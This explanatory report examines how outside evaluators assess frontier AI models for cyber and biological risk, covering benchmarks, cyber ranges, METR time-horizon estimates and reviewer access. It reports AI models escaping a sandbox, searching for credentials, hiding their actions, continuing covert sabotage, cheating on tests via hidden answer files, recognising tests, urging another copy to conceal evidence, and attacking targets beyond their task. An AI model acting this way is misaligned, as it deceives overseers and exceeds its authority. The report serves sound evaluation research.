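Interviews can reveal what specialists know but have not published, such as which step of an attack usually fails, but a statement quickly loses value as it passes from one person to another. Senator Mark Warner said that General Joshua Rudd, the head of US Cyber Command, had told him that an Anthropic model broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. After The Economist reported the conversation, a claim that AI had hacked the National Security Agency spread on social media. Straight Arrow rejected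 that claim in *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*. An analyst who wanted to use Rudd's remark would have to find out who directed the model, what access it started with, and whether anyone was defending the systems.

A survey of specialists depends less on any one source and shows how far they agree. Anthropic did something similar when it asked more than a dozen experts to rate Mythos Preview's help with biological weapons from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave a 4. A think tank could ask the same questions, but respondents who have not used the model can only report what they expect of it. Even people who have used it may judge it poorly, because several of Anthropic's experts thought it helped most where they knew least, and one cautioned that people also have trouble recognising errors outside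 their own field.

In a tabletop exercise, participants play roles such as a software maintainer, a hospital and a government agency, and respond as the organisers reveal a crisis in stages. If the organisers of an exercise in March 2026 had announced that a model had just found thousands of serious flaws, someone would soon have asked who would check and repair them all. That work turned out to be the main bottleneck. Exercises are good at exposing such gaps and confusion over who is in charge. But they provide no evidence that a model can do what the script assumes, and a vivid script may make an unlikely event feel probable.

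Analysts can also run experiments on released models. Schneier and Lie reported that Aisle, a security company, had replicated many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper models that anyone could use. This is good evidence that those particular flaws were within reach of other systems, but weaker evidence that the other systems are equally capable, because someone who repeats a published example already knows there is a flaw to find. Cal Newport went further in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, suggesting that Mythos Preview might be better understood as Opus 4.6 tuned to do well on a few benchmarks. UK AISI ran both models on its own tests, where Mythos Preview did clearly better and became the first model to complete a simulated takeover of a corporate network. Comparing released models could not have settled that dispute, because it required testing Mythos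 Preview itself.

### A warning about loss of control

The two most instructive outside readings of the announcement hardly overlap. The Institute for Security and Technology published its reading on 29 April. In *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) urged policymakers to look beyond the model's use as a tool for hackers and ask what it might do when pursuing a difficult goal under imperfect constraints.

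Verma and Tkeshelashvili began with Anthropic's disclosures about earlier versions of the model. Those versions had escaped a closed environment and publicised the exploit, searched for credentials, shut down more computing jobs than a user had asked them to, and sometimes tried to hide what they had done. Verma and Tkeshelashvili matched these episodes to a list of warning indicators that their institute had published in February, based on a method that intelligence agencies use. For example, they classed the search for credentials as unauthorised acquisition of resources.

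Their other premises concern the limits of testing. Anthropic estimated that in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, the model privately considered that it might be in a test, which makes its good behaviour in those tests less reassuring. The most concerning behaviour appeared only in monitored internal use, after the model had passed a 24-hour review. Verma and Tkeshelashvili concluded that pre-release testing is necessary but control should depend mainly on staged deployment, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation.

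The disclosures are credible, since a company has little reason to invent stories about its model deleting evidence. Matching them to kinds of failure shows that the model has produced examples of each, but estimating risk also requires the number of runs in which nothing went wrong. Verma and Tkeshelashvili acknowledge that Anthropic called the episodes rare and attributed nearly all the severe ones to earlier versions.

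UK AISI's sabotage tests support a narrower version of Verma and Tkeshelashvili's warning. According to their account, the institute did not see the model start sabotage on its own. But when testers gave it a record in which sabotage was already under way, it continued at twice the rate of its predecessors, and did so covertly in most of those cases. This is a reason to worry about long-running tasks in which something has already gone wrong or an attacker has planted instructions, but it is not evidence that the model would start sabotage unprompted.

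In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the AI Security Institute explained that it had explicitly directed the model to attack and had given it network access. The results therefore describe what a person could do by misusing the model, and they do not support treating misuse as the lesser concern.

Hardly any test could count against the theory if bad behaviour counts as a warning and good behaviour counts for little because the model may have suspected a test. Monitoring real use partly solves this problem, because a long record with few incidents would be real evidence of safety. The warning later gained some support when Anthropic, in its September card for Mythos 5.1, reported increased uncertainty because of recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

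### An objection about verification

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research non-profit. She objected that Anthropic had made large claims without the evidence needed to check them. It had provided no comparison with existing automated security tools and no false-positive rate (the share of reported flaws that turn out not to be real), and it had not allowed even a limited release for independent evaluation. She concluded that the restriction kept experts from validating the company's claims, while Anthropic could present it as a public service and so improve its "safety first" image.

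Khlaaf was largely right about the missing comparison. The standard automated tool is a fuzzer, which feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs and waits for it to crash. According to flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a hostile review of the card, the word does not appear in the seven pages on cybersecurity. Elsewhere, Anthropic reported that the model had found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without catching it. But one success picked by the company does not show how the model compares with other tools overall. UK AISI didn't make that comparison either, because it compared Mythos Preview with other AI models.

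An independent check by Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, was less favorable. He found that only one of the five flaws the model flagged in his code was real, and that it was of low severity. AI Productivity reported that he saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools. Five reports on a single program are far too few to settle whether it does, but Khlaaf had asked for this kind of comparison.

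Anthropic partly answered the question about false positives in May. In April the public knew only that human reviewers had examined 198 reports and agreed with the model's severity rating 89% of the time. Anthropic's May update covered 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical. Six independent security firms checked most of them, and Anthropic checked the rest. They found that 90.6% were real and 9.4% were false alarms. Only 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated, and another 28% were real but less serious.

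These figures make the announcement hard to dismiss as empty, but they cover only 1,752 of the 6,202 flaws that the model had rated high or critical, and none of the nearly 17,000 that it had rated lower. A reader needs to know how Anthropic chose which reports to send out, because starting with the most convincing ones would inflate the rate. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, on Schneier on Security, Schneier found something "fishy" in the data and objected to the company's refusal to release details.

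Khlaaf's premise about access was too broad if she meant that no independent body could examine the model. UK AISI, which is not part of Anthropic, confirmed an advance over earlier models within days of the announcement. It also said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system, because its simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

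A narrower version of her objection still holds. UK AISI tested attacks on simulated networks, whereas Anthropic's most dramatic claim was that the model had found thousands of serious flaws in real software. Nobody outside the company and its chosen reviewers could check that claim as a whole. UK AISI is also a government body, and its access did not help researchers like Khlaaf. Anthropic's reasons for keeping the model from the public do not explain why it could not have given a few more evaluators access under strict security, although each additional user adds some risk of a leak. In October 2026 the company opened its most capable models to security professionals who apply through a three-tier programme. A technically skilled reviewer might gain access that way, but the programme is for security work, not for checking Anthropic's claims.

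The restriction may have improved Anthropic's image, but that has no bearing on whether the model was dangerous. The company's motive does matter when outsiders interpret a system card. They tend to trust alarming statements because they assume a company would prefer to hide them, but Khlaaf points out that an alarming claim about capability can also be good publicity. Verma and Tkeshelashvili rely mainly on reports that the model concealed its actions, which are more trustworthy than the headline claims about hacking because they are less flattering.

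Their remedy would worsen the problem Khlaaf describes, though. If control depends mainly on live monitoring, the best evidence of safety will be in the developer's own logs, and outsiders have even less access to those than to a model before release. In a September 2026 article listed by the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf called it a conflict of interest for companies to report on the risks of their own products.

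### What a system card must disclose

To check a security claim, an outside reader needs at least the following:

- **Version and safeguards:** which version of the model each test used, on what date, and with which safeguards switched on.
- **Conditions:** what tools, time, computing budget and human guidance the model had, and whether anyone was defending the target.
- **All attempts:** how many runs the testers made and how many failed, including for any incident the developer describes as rare.
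- **False alarms:** how many findings the model produced, how the developer chose which ones to check, who checked them, and how many were wrong.
- **Baselines:** how existing tools, earlier models and unaided people did on the same task.
- **Thresholds:** what result would have changed the verdict, when the developer decided on it, and whether the wording has changed since.
- **Outside testers:** who they were, and what they could examine and publish.
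- **Withheld evidence:** what the developer is keeping back, why, and when it will publish it. For many unpatched flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the full description. Once the description is public, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the text has not changed.

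## Testing an unreleased model

OpenAI gave SecureBio access to two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. SecureBio could assess them in that time because it already had its tasks, answer keys and scores from human experts. An outside body that starts designing its tests only when the model arrives will probably run out of time.

### The steps of an assessment

A hands-on assessment has seven steps, and few people have the skills for all of them.

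| Step | Subject experts | Machine-learning engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a threat model | Decide which attackers and harms matter most | Advise on what current models can plausibly do |
| Turn it into tasks | Write realistic problems and leave out hazardous detail | Build the test environment and a way to check answers automatically |
| Set a baseline | Find people with the right skills, or do the tasks themselves | Give people and models the same task as far as possible |
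| Draw out the model's best performance | Suggest what a competent user would try next | Set up tools, prompts and computing budgets |
| Score the runs | Judge open-ended answers | Detect refusals, crashes and cheating |
| Estimate uncertainty | Judge how far the tasks differ from a real attack | Repeat the runs and calculate intervals |
| State what the result implies | Relate the score to actual attackers and defences | Explain what a stronger setup might change |

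Experts from policy organisations contribute most at the beginning and end of testing. Someone who has studied weapons programmes knows where they tend to stall, which matters because a model's help makes little difference at steps that were never difficult. SecureBio's ABC-Bench follows the stages by which a person might make a virus from ordered DNA, from designing the fragments to assembling them with a laboratory robot. Engineers then have to turn each stage into something a program can mark, such as a working script, which removes much of the realism.

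The choice of baseline can change the verdict. For a test on faulty laboratory protocols, OpenAI had 19 scientists with doctorates answer the same 108 questions as its models. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the median expert scored 42%, while the experts' consensus answers scored 54%. If a model scored 48%, a claim that it "exceeds experts" would depend on which of these figures the developer picked. Few testers can afford a control group like the one Hong and colleagues used to measure uplift.

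The fourth step, which testers call elicitation, depends most heavily on engineers. A language model on its own only produces text. To test it as an attacker might use it, engineers connect it to a harness, a program that lets it run commands, read the results and try again. They also decide how many tokens, or fragments of text, it may process. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the institute allows only 2.5 million tokens per task on its shorter cyber tests so that it can compare models across several years. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate a trend. The institute acknowledges that the limit understates what these models can do, so it is poorly suited to finding out the worst a model could do.

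Refusals complicate both elicitation and scoring. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of SecureBio's questions about especially dangerous human pathogens, but did better than GPT-5.5 on the few it answered. Testers who count each refusal as a wrong answer will underestimate a knowledgeable model. If they exclude refusals, the score covers only a small and perhaps unusually easy part of the test. Evaluators therefore ask for a version without refusal training, sometimes called "railfree" or "helpful-only". Refusals can also be hard to count, because GPT-5.5 sometimes refused and then did part of the task anyway.

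For this reason, somebody has to read the transcripts. SecureBio's staff read those from ABC-Bench and found that GPT-5.5 reasoned well about biology but sometimes made simple mistakes with its tools, such as wrong indentation in a Python script. A biologist might take the low score for a gap in knowledge, when an engineer would recognise a fault that a better harness or a patient user could fix in minutes.

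### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's best-known test is based on a common laboratory problem, in which an experiment has failed and the person who ran it has no experienced colleague to ask. *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how SecureBio turned this problem into a benchmark. SecureBio recruited virologists, many of them at a professional conference, who had at least one year of graduate-level research experience and almost six on average. Sixty-eight experts wrote more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio then gave the questions to non-experts with a search engine and removed those they could answer.

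That left 322 questions, 221 of which include an image, such as a photograph of a result to interpret. SecureBio also excluded a small amount of virology that it considered too hazardous. Scientists use the methods in the test every day for harmless research, so the test measures the ability to do dangerous work only indirectly, through skills that would carry over to it.

For the baseline, virologists answered questions matched to the areas they considered their strongest. Even with internet access, they averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, the leading model when SecureBio published the results in 2025, scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions each of them had answered. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%, and an October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6%. The first model to beat the median expert was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released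 in February 2024, so models had been outperforming the median expert for more than a year before anyone measured it.

Experts do surprisingly badly in their own field. SecureBio's explanation is that each correct answer represents the consensus of a few virologists, and that individual experts are worse at identifying the consensus than it had expected. Models are good at it, presumably because they have learned from the writings of the whole field. The comparison with a single expert is therefore less dramatic than it sounds, but the result is hardly less worrying, since a person with a failed experiment needs exactly that consensus. SecureBio also found a few questions on which models consistently gave a different answer from the key. If the key is wrong on those questions, the test marks the better answer as a mistake, and this will happen more often as models improve.

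A baseline also applies only to the set of questions it was measured on. OpenAI uses a set of 350 virology questions from SecureBio and reports an average human score of 40% on them. A model that scored 44% on this set would barely beat that average, but the same score on the other set would be about double the experts' result.

Scores have kept rising in 2026. The later of the two GPT-5.5 versions reached 52.0%, more than any virologist who took the test, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done that before. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives GPT-5.6 Sol a score of about 54% without OpenAI's own harness. SecureBio's 0.3-point margin for the GPT-5.5 score is so small that it can reflect only repeated runs of the same questions. If we treat the 322 questions as a sample of all virology problems, the margin is up to about 5.5 points either way. The lead over human experts is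 much larger than that. The two-point gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may be due to chance, although the comparison is somewhat more precise than one between two separate samples because both models answered the same questions.

The expert baseline also no longer separates the most capable models from the rest. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers a model built for programming that did no better on this test than other openly available models, yet roughly matched the human experts.

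SecureBio tries to keep its answers from leaking into training data, which would let a model repeat an answer instead of working it out. It keeps some tasks to itself and compares models' scores on those with their scores on the tasks it shares. It also plants distinctive strings of text in its tests so it can search for leaked copies. When it runs a private test for a developer, SecureBio withholds the solutions and reports only overall scores, so the developer can't train its model to do better on particular questions.

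In an analysis for Epoch AI, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) argued that biology benchmarks are more informative when models fail them. A model that can't answer practical questions probably adds little risk, but a high score doesn't show whether it could help an amateur complete the physical work. They thought the virology test more informative than its main rivals because it covers practical knowledge that textbooks leave out, but they were still sceptical of inferring uplift from it. The trial by Hong and colleagues supports their scepticism, since novices with AI had no clear advantage in the laboratory even though the best models already outscored most virologists on the test.

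Ho and Berg nonetheless thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 in 2025, because the company could no longer rule out the danger. Their view seems right, because a high score removes one of the easier reasons to believe a model wouldn't help someone make a weapon.

SecureBio also has specialists talk to the model to learn more. Three staff members, with doctorates and a combined 36 years of laboratory experience, spent about 22 hours with the GPT-5.5 versions. When one gave the model a research aim and a set of samples, it proposed experiments that largely matched a then-unpublished follow-up study. It also misread a paper and defended the mistake until the tester pointed it out. SecureBio concluded that the model's caution about practical detail would probably make it less helpful to novices, but that it might help experienced people plan.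 A fixed list of questions would not have revealed this difference. But the conclusion rests on three people's impressions, with no comparison group, and SecureBio did not systematically test whether a determined user could get past the safeguards.

SecureBio measured GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards separately, after OpenAI had released the model to a limited group. The model answered 99% of harmless biology questions but refused only 66% of high-risk ones, whereas the best systems refuse more than 90%.

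### UK AISI's simulated network

UK AISI's cyber range, "The Last Ones", is a useful comparison because the model has to act instead of answering questions. The range has about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts without any passwords and must find weaknesses, steal credentials and move from machine to machine until it reaches a protected database, in a chain of 32 steps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the testers group the steps into nine milestones so they can give credit for partial progress. They estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

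In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had finished the whole chain in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of the model finished it in 6 of 10 attempts in tests reported in May. Ten attempts per version are too few to establish that the success rate had doubled.

Ten attempts are too few for that. The Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate which true success rates are compatible with a small number of trials. For *n* trials, an observed rate *p* and *z* = 1.96, which corresponds to 95% confidence, its limits are:

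(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With 3 successes in 10, the interval runs from about 11% to 60%. With 6 in 10, it runs from about 31% to 83%, so the two overlap a great deal. If chance alone had distributed the nine successes among the twenty runs, a gap of three or more between the two versions would appear about 37% of the time. The newer version may well be better, and it also completed a second range that the earlier one had failed to complete, but the two scores on this range are weak evidence of improvement. Such figures can also shift easily. The Decoder first reported 2 successes in 10 for GPT-5.5, and the institute's May post gave 3 in 10.

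The average number of steps completed uses more of the data. In April, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. The average can still understate what a model can do, because a model may get stuck at one difficult step and never reach later ones it could have completed.

The difference between 11% and 60% may matter less for a security judgement than it seems, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds independently 11% of the time and nobody notices the failures, ten attempts give about a 68% chance of at least one success. At 60% per attempt, at least one success in ten is almost certain. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of one full-length run with Opus 4.6 at roughly $85, and at that price a few failures would not deter many criminals.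 However, this argument depends mostly on the assumption that nobody notices the failures, which can't be tested on a range without active defenders.

The institute stopped each run at 100 million tokens, so a failed run shows only that the model did not succeed within that budget. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the institute's study of seven earlier models on its ranges, found that each tenfold increase in computing budget brought roughly the same gain in performance, and it found no point at which the gains stopped.

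By December the institute had a much harder range, which AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes as a simulated company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's Hindustan Times article, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

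Twelve successes in 12 runs imply a true rate of at least about 76%, which is a much firmer result statistically than 3 in 10. But a mistake in the router's setup had let the models reach protected internal services from the start, although they still had no login credentials. The testers had also turned off one of Windows' main protections for technical reasons, and no security team was watching. Confidence intervals don't account for errors in the test setup. Building a realistic network takes specialists in computer security, and the institute had help from the security company SpecterOps and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. They all missed the router mistake, which is a good reason for evaluators to publish their setups in enough detail for others to find the faults.

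### Three time horizons for one model

METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 ran into a problem that more runs would not have solved. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled human. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day. METR then fits a curve to the results, which we can write as:

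chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here *t* is the time a human needs, *h* is the time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%. The estimate of *h* depends mainly on the longest tasks, because a capable model completes nearly all the short ones. If it also completes most of the long ones, the point where the curve would drop to 50% can't be determined from the data.

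GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of those long tasks. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, the model found hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than it had in any other public model tested with the same harness, and the estimate depended on what it did with those runs:

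| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work, an implausibly long project for GPT-5.6 Sol to complete. Excluding the runs with cheating removed all the data from several of the most informative long tasks, so almost no data remained to limit how high the estimate could go.

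METR's usual rule, which counts a run in which the model cheated as a failure, is sensible for measuring honest work. It has a serious drawback as a safety estimate because it may understate the model's capability, since the model might have solved the problem properly if the shortcut had not been there. Counting the run as a success may overstate capability, because real work won't come with a hidden answer file. The figures of 11.3 and 270 hours are best read as rough outer limits for the point estimate, and they are too far apart to support much of a conclusion.

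METR agreed that none of the three was a robust measurement. It still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores provided by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The judgement is plausible, but it relies less on METR's own test than a reader would expect of an outside evaluation. The trend is also a weak basis for ruling out a sudden jump in capabilities, which a pre-release test should detect.

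The cheating was itself a finding, because a model that looks for hidden answers when told to solve a problem may also ignore instructions when it has access to a company's real systems. METR warned that the cheating rate depends partly on how testers word the prompts and the task, so it does not carry over directly to ordinary use.

### When the model recognises the test

Cheating and evaluation awareness often occur together. A model is evaluation-aware when it infers or suspects that it is being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment, and in 29% of transcripts Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test.

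If a model recognises that it is being tested, its good behaviour is less reassuring. It might also do badly on a capability test on purpose, so a low score would not show that it lacks the skill. Alarming results are affected much less, because a model can't fake the ability to break into a network, and its misbehaviour is still real even if it suspects a test.

Test results can be much less informative if the model recognises that it is being tested. If testers run 1,000 scenarios and see no misconduct, they can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 0.3%, by the rule of thumb that the upper limit is three divided by the number of runs. But if the model always behaves well when it suspects a test, only the runs in which it suspected nothing are informative. The limit rises only slightly, to about 0.42%, if it suspected a test in 29% of the runs, leaving 710, but it rises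 to 6% if it suspected one in 95% of them, leaving 50.

A moderate amount of suspicion therefore does little damage, provided testers can measure it. But they can count only the suspicion that appears in the model's written reasoning, and a model may recognise a test without writing that down. The runs in which the model expresses no suspicion may also be the ones with little to tempt it into misconduct, in which case even those 710 runs are weaker evidence than they appear.

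METR drew a more hopeful conclusion from GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's misconduct was fairly obvious, and OpenAI detected it and told METR. METR took this as a sign that the company would also notice something worse, such as a model systematically seeking power. But METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to hide their misconduct.

The argument has some force, since a company that finds and reports embarrassing incidents is at least looking for them. But catching clumsy misconduct does not show how often the same monitoring would catch careful misconduct. The incidents OpenAI reported included attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence. An evaluator could measure the monitors' detection rate directly by planting known examples of concealed misconduct in the logs and counting how many the monitors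 find. METR thinks that traditional pre-release tests cannot confirm whether models are learning to evade monitoring, because confirming this requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

Evaluators have several partial remedies. METR asked for the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and could look there for signs of suspicion or cheating. It also praised OpenAI for not training the model against what appears in that reasoning. A model punished for writing down bad intentions may learn to stop writing them down. On virology questions, where a model might look up the answers, OpenAI blocks certain websites, uses a classifier to search the browsing records for cheating, and has people review each flagged run.

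A more realistic test would be harder for a model to recognise, but realism can be dangerous. UK AISI used to give agents internet access in some cyber evaluations because real attackers have it. In August 2026 it reported that, in a small number of runs, agents had used that access to take sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes AISI made before resuming most of its work: tighter limits on internet access, monitoring of evaluations while they run, and a review of how it designs its tests. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off. This protects outsiders, but a company network with no outside connection is also a strong sign to a capable model that it is being tested.

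## How much access a reviewer needs and what it puts at risk

METR could search GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning for signs of cheating only because OpenAI let METR read it. Testers who saw only the finished answers would have had to guess whether the model had cheated. Deeper access lets reviewers check more of a developer's claims, but it also means a thief or a careless evaluator could expose more.

### What each kind of access lets a reviewer check

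Reviewers usually describe access to a model as black-box, grey-box or white-box. With black-box access, they give the model questions or tasks and see only what it produces. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. White-box access covers everything inside the model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), activations (the numbers it computes while working on an answer) and gradients (how small changes to the model would alter its output). Documents, data and interviews with staff are a separate kind of access, because they concern the company as well as the model.

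| Access | What the reviewer sees | A claim they can check | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Answers and completed tasks | "The product refuses to help with weapons" | Abilities that better prompting would bring out |
| Partial internal information | Reasoning traces, word probabilities, filter decisions | "The model failed because it lacks the skill" | Anything the model knows or intends but does not write down |
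| Full model internals | Weights, activations, gradients | "The model is not doing badly on purpose" | The company's other models, and how staff use this one |
| Documents, data and staff | Training data, logs, internal test results, interviews | "We followed our own release rules" | Records that the company withholds or falsifies |

Definitions of black-box and grey-box access vary. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts reasoning traces, the model's written working, as black-box access, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts them as grey-box. A reader who learns only that a reviewer "had black-box access" can't tell whether the reviewer saw the reasoning, so a report should list what the reviewer received.

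Reviewers who can only send queries to a model can show that a danger exists, but they can seldom rule one out. If the model writes a working attack program, it clearly has that ability, but a failure may just mean that the testers prompted it poorly, and they can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Charnock and colleagues note that query-based methods have also proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave.

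Reasoning traces help reviewers distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that refuses or holds back. Word probabilities can greatly reduce the testing needed. If a model has a 0.001 probability of answering "yes" to a yes-or-no question, a reviewer who can see the probabilities learns this from one query, while a reviewer who can't would need about 3,000 queries to have a 95% chance of seeing "yes" even once. The saving is much smaller for a long task such as a cyberattack, because the model could reach the same harmful result through a vast number of word sequences.

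Some developers also let reviewers fine-tune a model, or train it further on their own examples. A little of this training can remove the model's refusals and show what it could do for someone who got past them. This matters most when customers will also be able to fine-tune the model.

With full access to a model's internals, reviewers can look for knowledge that the model has but does not use, and for signs that it is deliberately doing badly on a test. The evidence for these methods comes from models whose weights anyone can download. When Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried the methods on a closed model, so expecting them to be useful there was a reasonable extrapolation.

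A reviewer can know one model perfectly and still know little about the rest of the company. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which auditors examine the best-behaved product and miss a riskier one. A developer may have research models, previews for partners, special versions for customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. A reviewer with the right logs might have found the 11-month gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters. Embedded assessors, whom OpenAI has promised to admit, may be better placed to see such logs.

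Charnock and colleagues combine model access, information and time into three levels. They suggest the lowest level for minor updates and low-risk models, the middle one for significant jumps in capability, and the highest for step changes or for cases where the release decision depends on the results. They think companies could offer the middle level now. A model like Astra, which OpenAI placed at its Critical threshold for cyber, seems to warrant the highest level.

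### Claims a reviewer cannot verify

More information helps only if it is true, and outside evaluators often have no way to check. In a 2025 evaluation, OpenAI formally assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results. Such a statement has some value because a company that puts a falsehood in writing risks its reputation. But METR still had to accept OpenAI's judgement of what counted as a contradiction.

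Evaluators can't always be sure which model they are testing. Brundage and colleagues report that providers have switched to weaker or compressed versions when their servers were overloaded, without telling the evaluators. Others have updated a model halfway through a test, which made the earlier results useless. Some companies also decline to promise that they won't train on the evaluators' questions.

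Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for how far a reader can rely on an audit. At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks or months on one system and take the company's statements largely at face value. They can find glaring problems but would miss intentional concealment. At the next level, they spend at least several months, repeat a sample of the company's own tests, and confirm that the model they examined is the one in use. They would catch cherry-picked results, but the company could still hide a whole training run. The top two levels are meant to detect deliberate deception, and Brundage and colleagues think neither is feasible yet.

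The paper describes the lowest level as the peak of current practice, so even the best outside reviews at that time depended on the developer's honesty. Several of its authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other bodies that would conduct these audits. They therefore have an interest in a larger role for auditors, although their account of current practice does not flatter those bodies.

They propose that auditors draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do, when a company refuses to provide information without a good reason. A policy analyst with no access at all could apply the same rule to a system card. If a developer reports a refusal rate but won't say how many prompts it tried, the analyst should give the figure little weight.

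### Why a week is too short

Rare behaviour takes a lot of testing to find. If a model does something dangerous with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A test of 100 runs has only about a 9.5% chance of catching a dangerous behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs, because 1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 0.095. With 1,000 runs the chance is about 63%, and with 3,000 runs it is about 95%. If the model carried out a million such tasks a day after release, the behaviour would occur about 1,000 times a day.

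These figures assume that the testers notice every instance. If they or their monitoring software spot only half, the rate they can observe falls to one in 2,000, and they have about a 78% chance of catching the behaviour in 3,000 runs.

For short questions, 3,000 runs may take less than a day, but long tasks take much longer. GPT-6 Astra's median run on UK AISI's Zero Energy range took 42.6 hours and cost $429. If we treat these medians as averages, 3,000 runs would take 127,800 hours of model time and cost about $1.3 million. The testers would need to run about 760 copies at once to finish in a week, or about 190 to finish in four weeks. The developer has to allow that much traffic, and Brundage and colleagues complain of "crushingly low" limits on how fast evaluators may query a model.

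More computing power can shorten the total time the runs take, but it does much less to speed up the human work. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that fail, so they use existing tools to look for obvious problems. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less, compared with the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice considers appropriate for most evaluations. SecureBio's week with GPT-5.5 in April 2026 suggests that short review periods have continued.

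A longer testing window requires the developer to assign staff to support the evaluators, and it may delay the release. The model may also change during those weeks, so the evaluators could end up with good results for a version that is never released. A sensible compromise would be to start on an early version, which would give evaluators time to find faults in their own setup, and keep a few days to repeat the most important tests on the final version. Extra documents don't make up for a short window, because evaluators with a week to test a model have little chance to read them.

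### Testing with the safeguards off

Tests of the finished product reveal little about what would happen if its filters failed. UK AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) that the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks were entirely simulated supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that others will install.

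If the classifiers had been on, they might have stopped many of those runs early, and the testers would have learned more about the classifiers than about the model's tendencies. Detecting behaviour this frequent also doesn't take thousands of runs. Ten independent runs would have about a 97% chance of showing it at least once at Astra's rate, and about a 48% chance at GPT-5.6 Sol's. A small team could have found it in a week if OpenAI had let them switch the classifiers off.

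The two percentages compare one model with another, so they do not show how much protection the classifiers give. To measure that, testers would have to repeat the same tasks with the classifiers on. The rates also come from scenarios that gave the model an opportunity to attack, which most real tasks would not.

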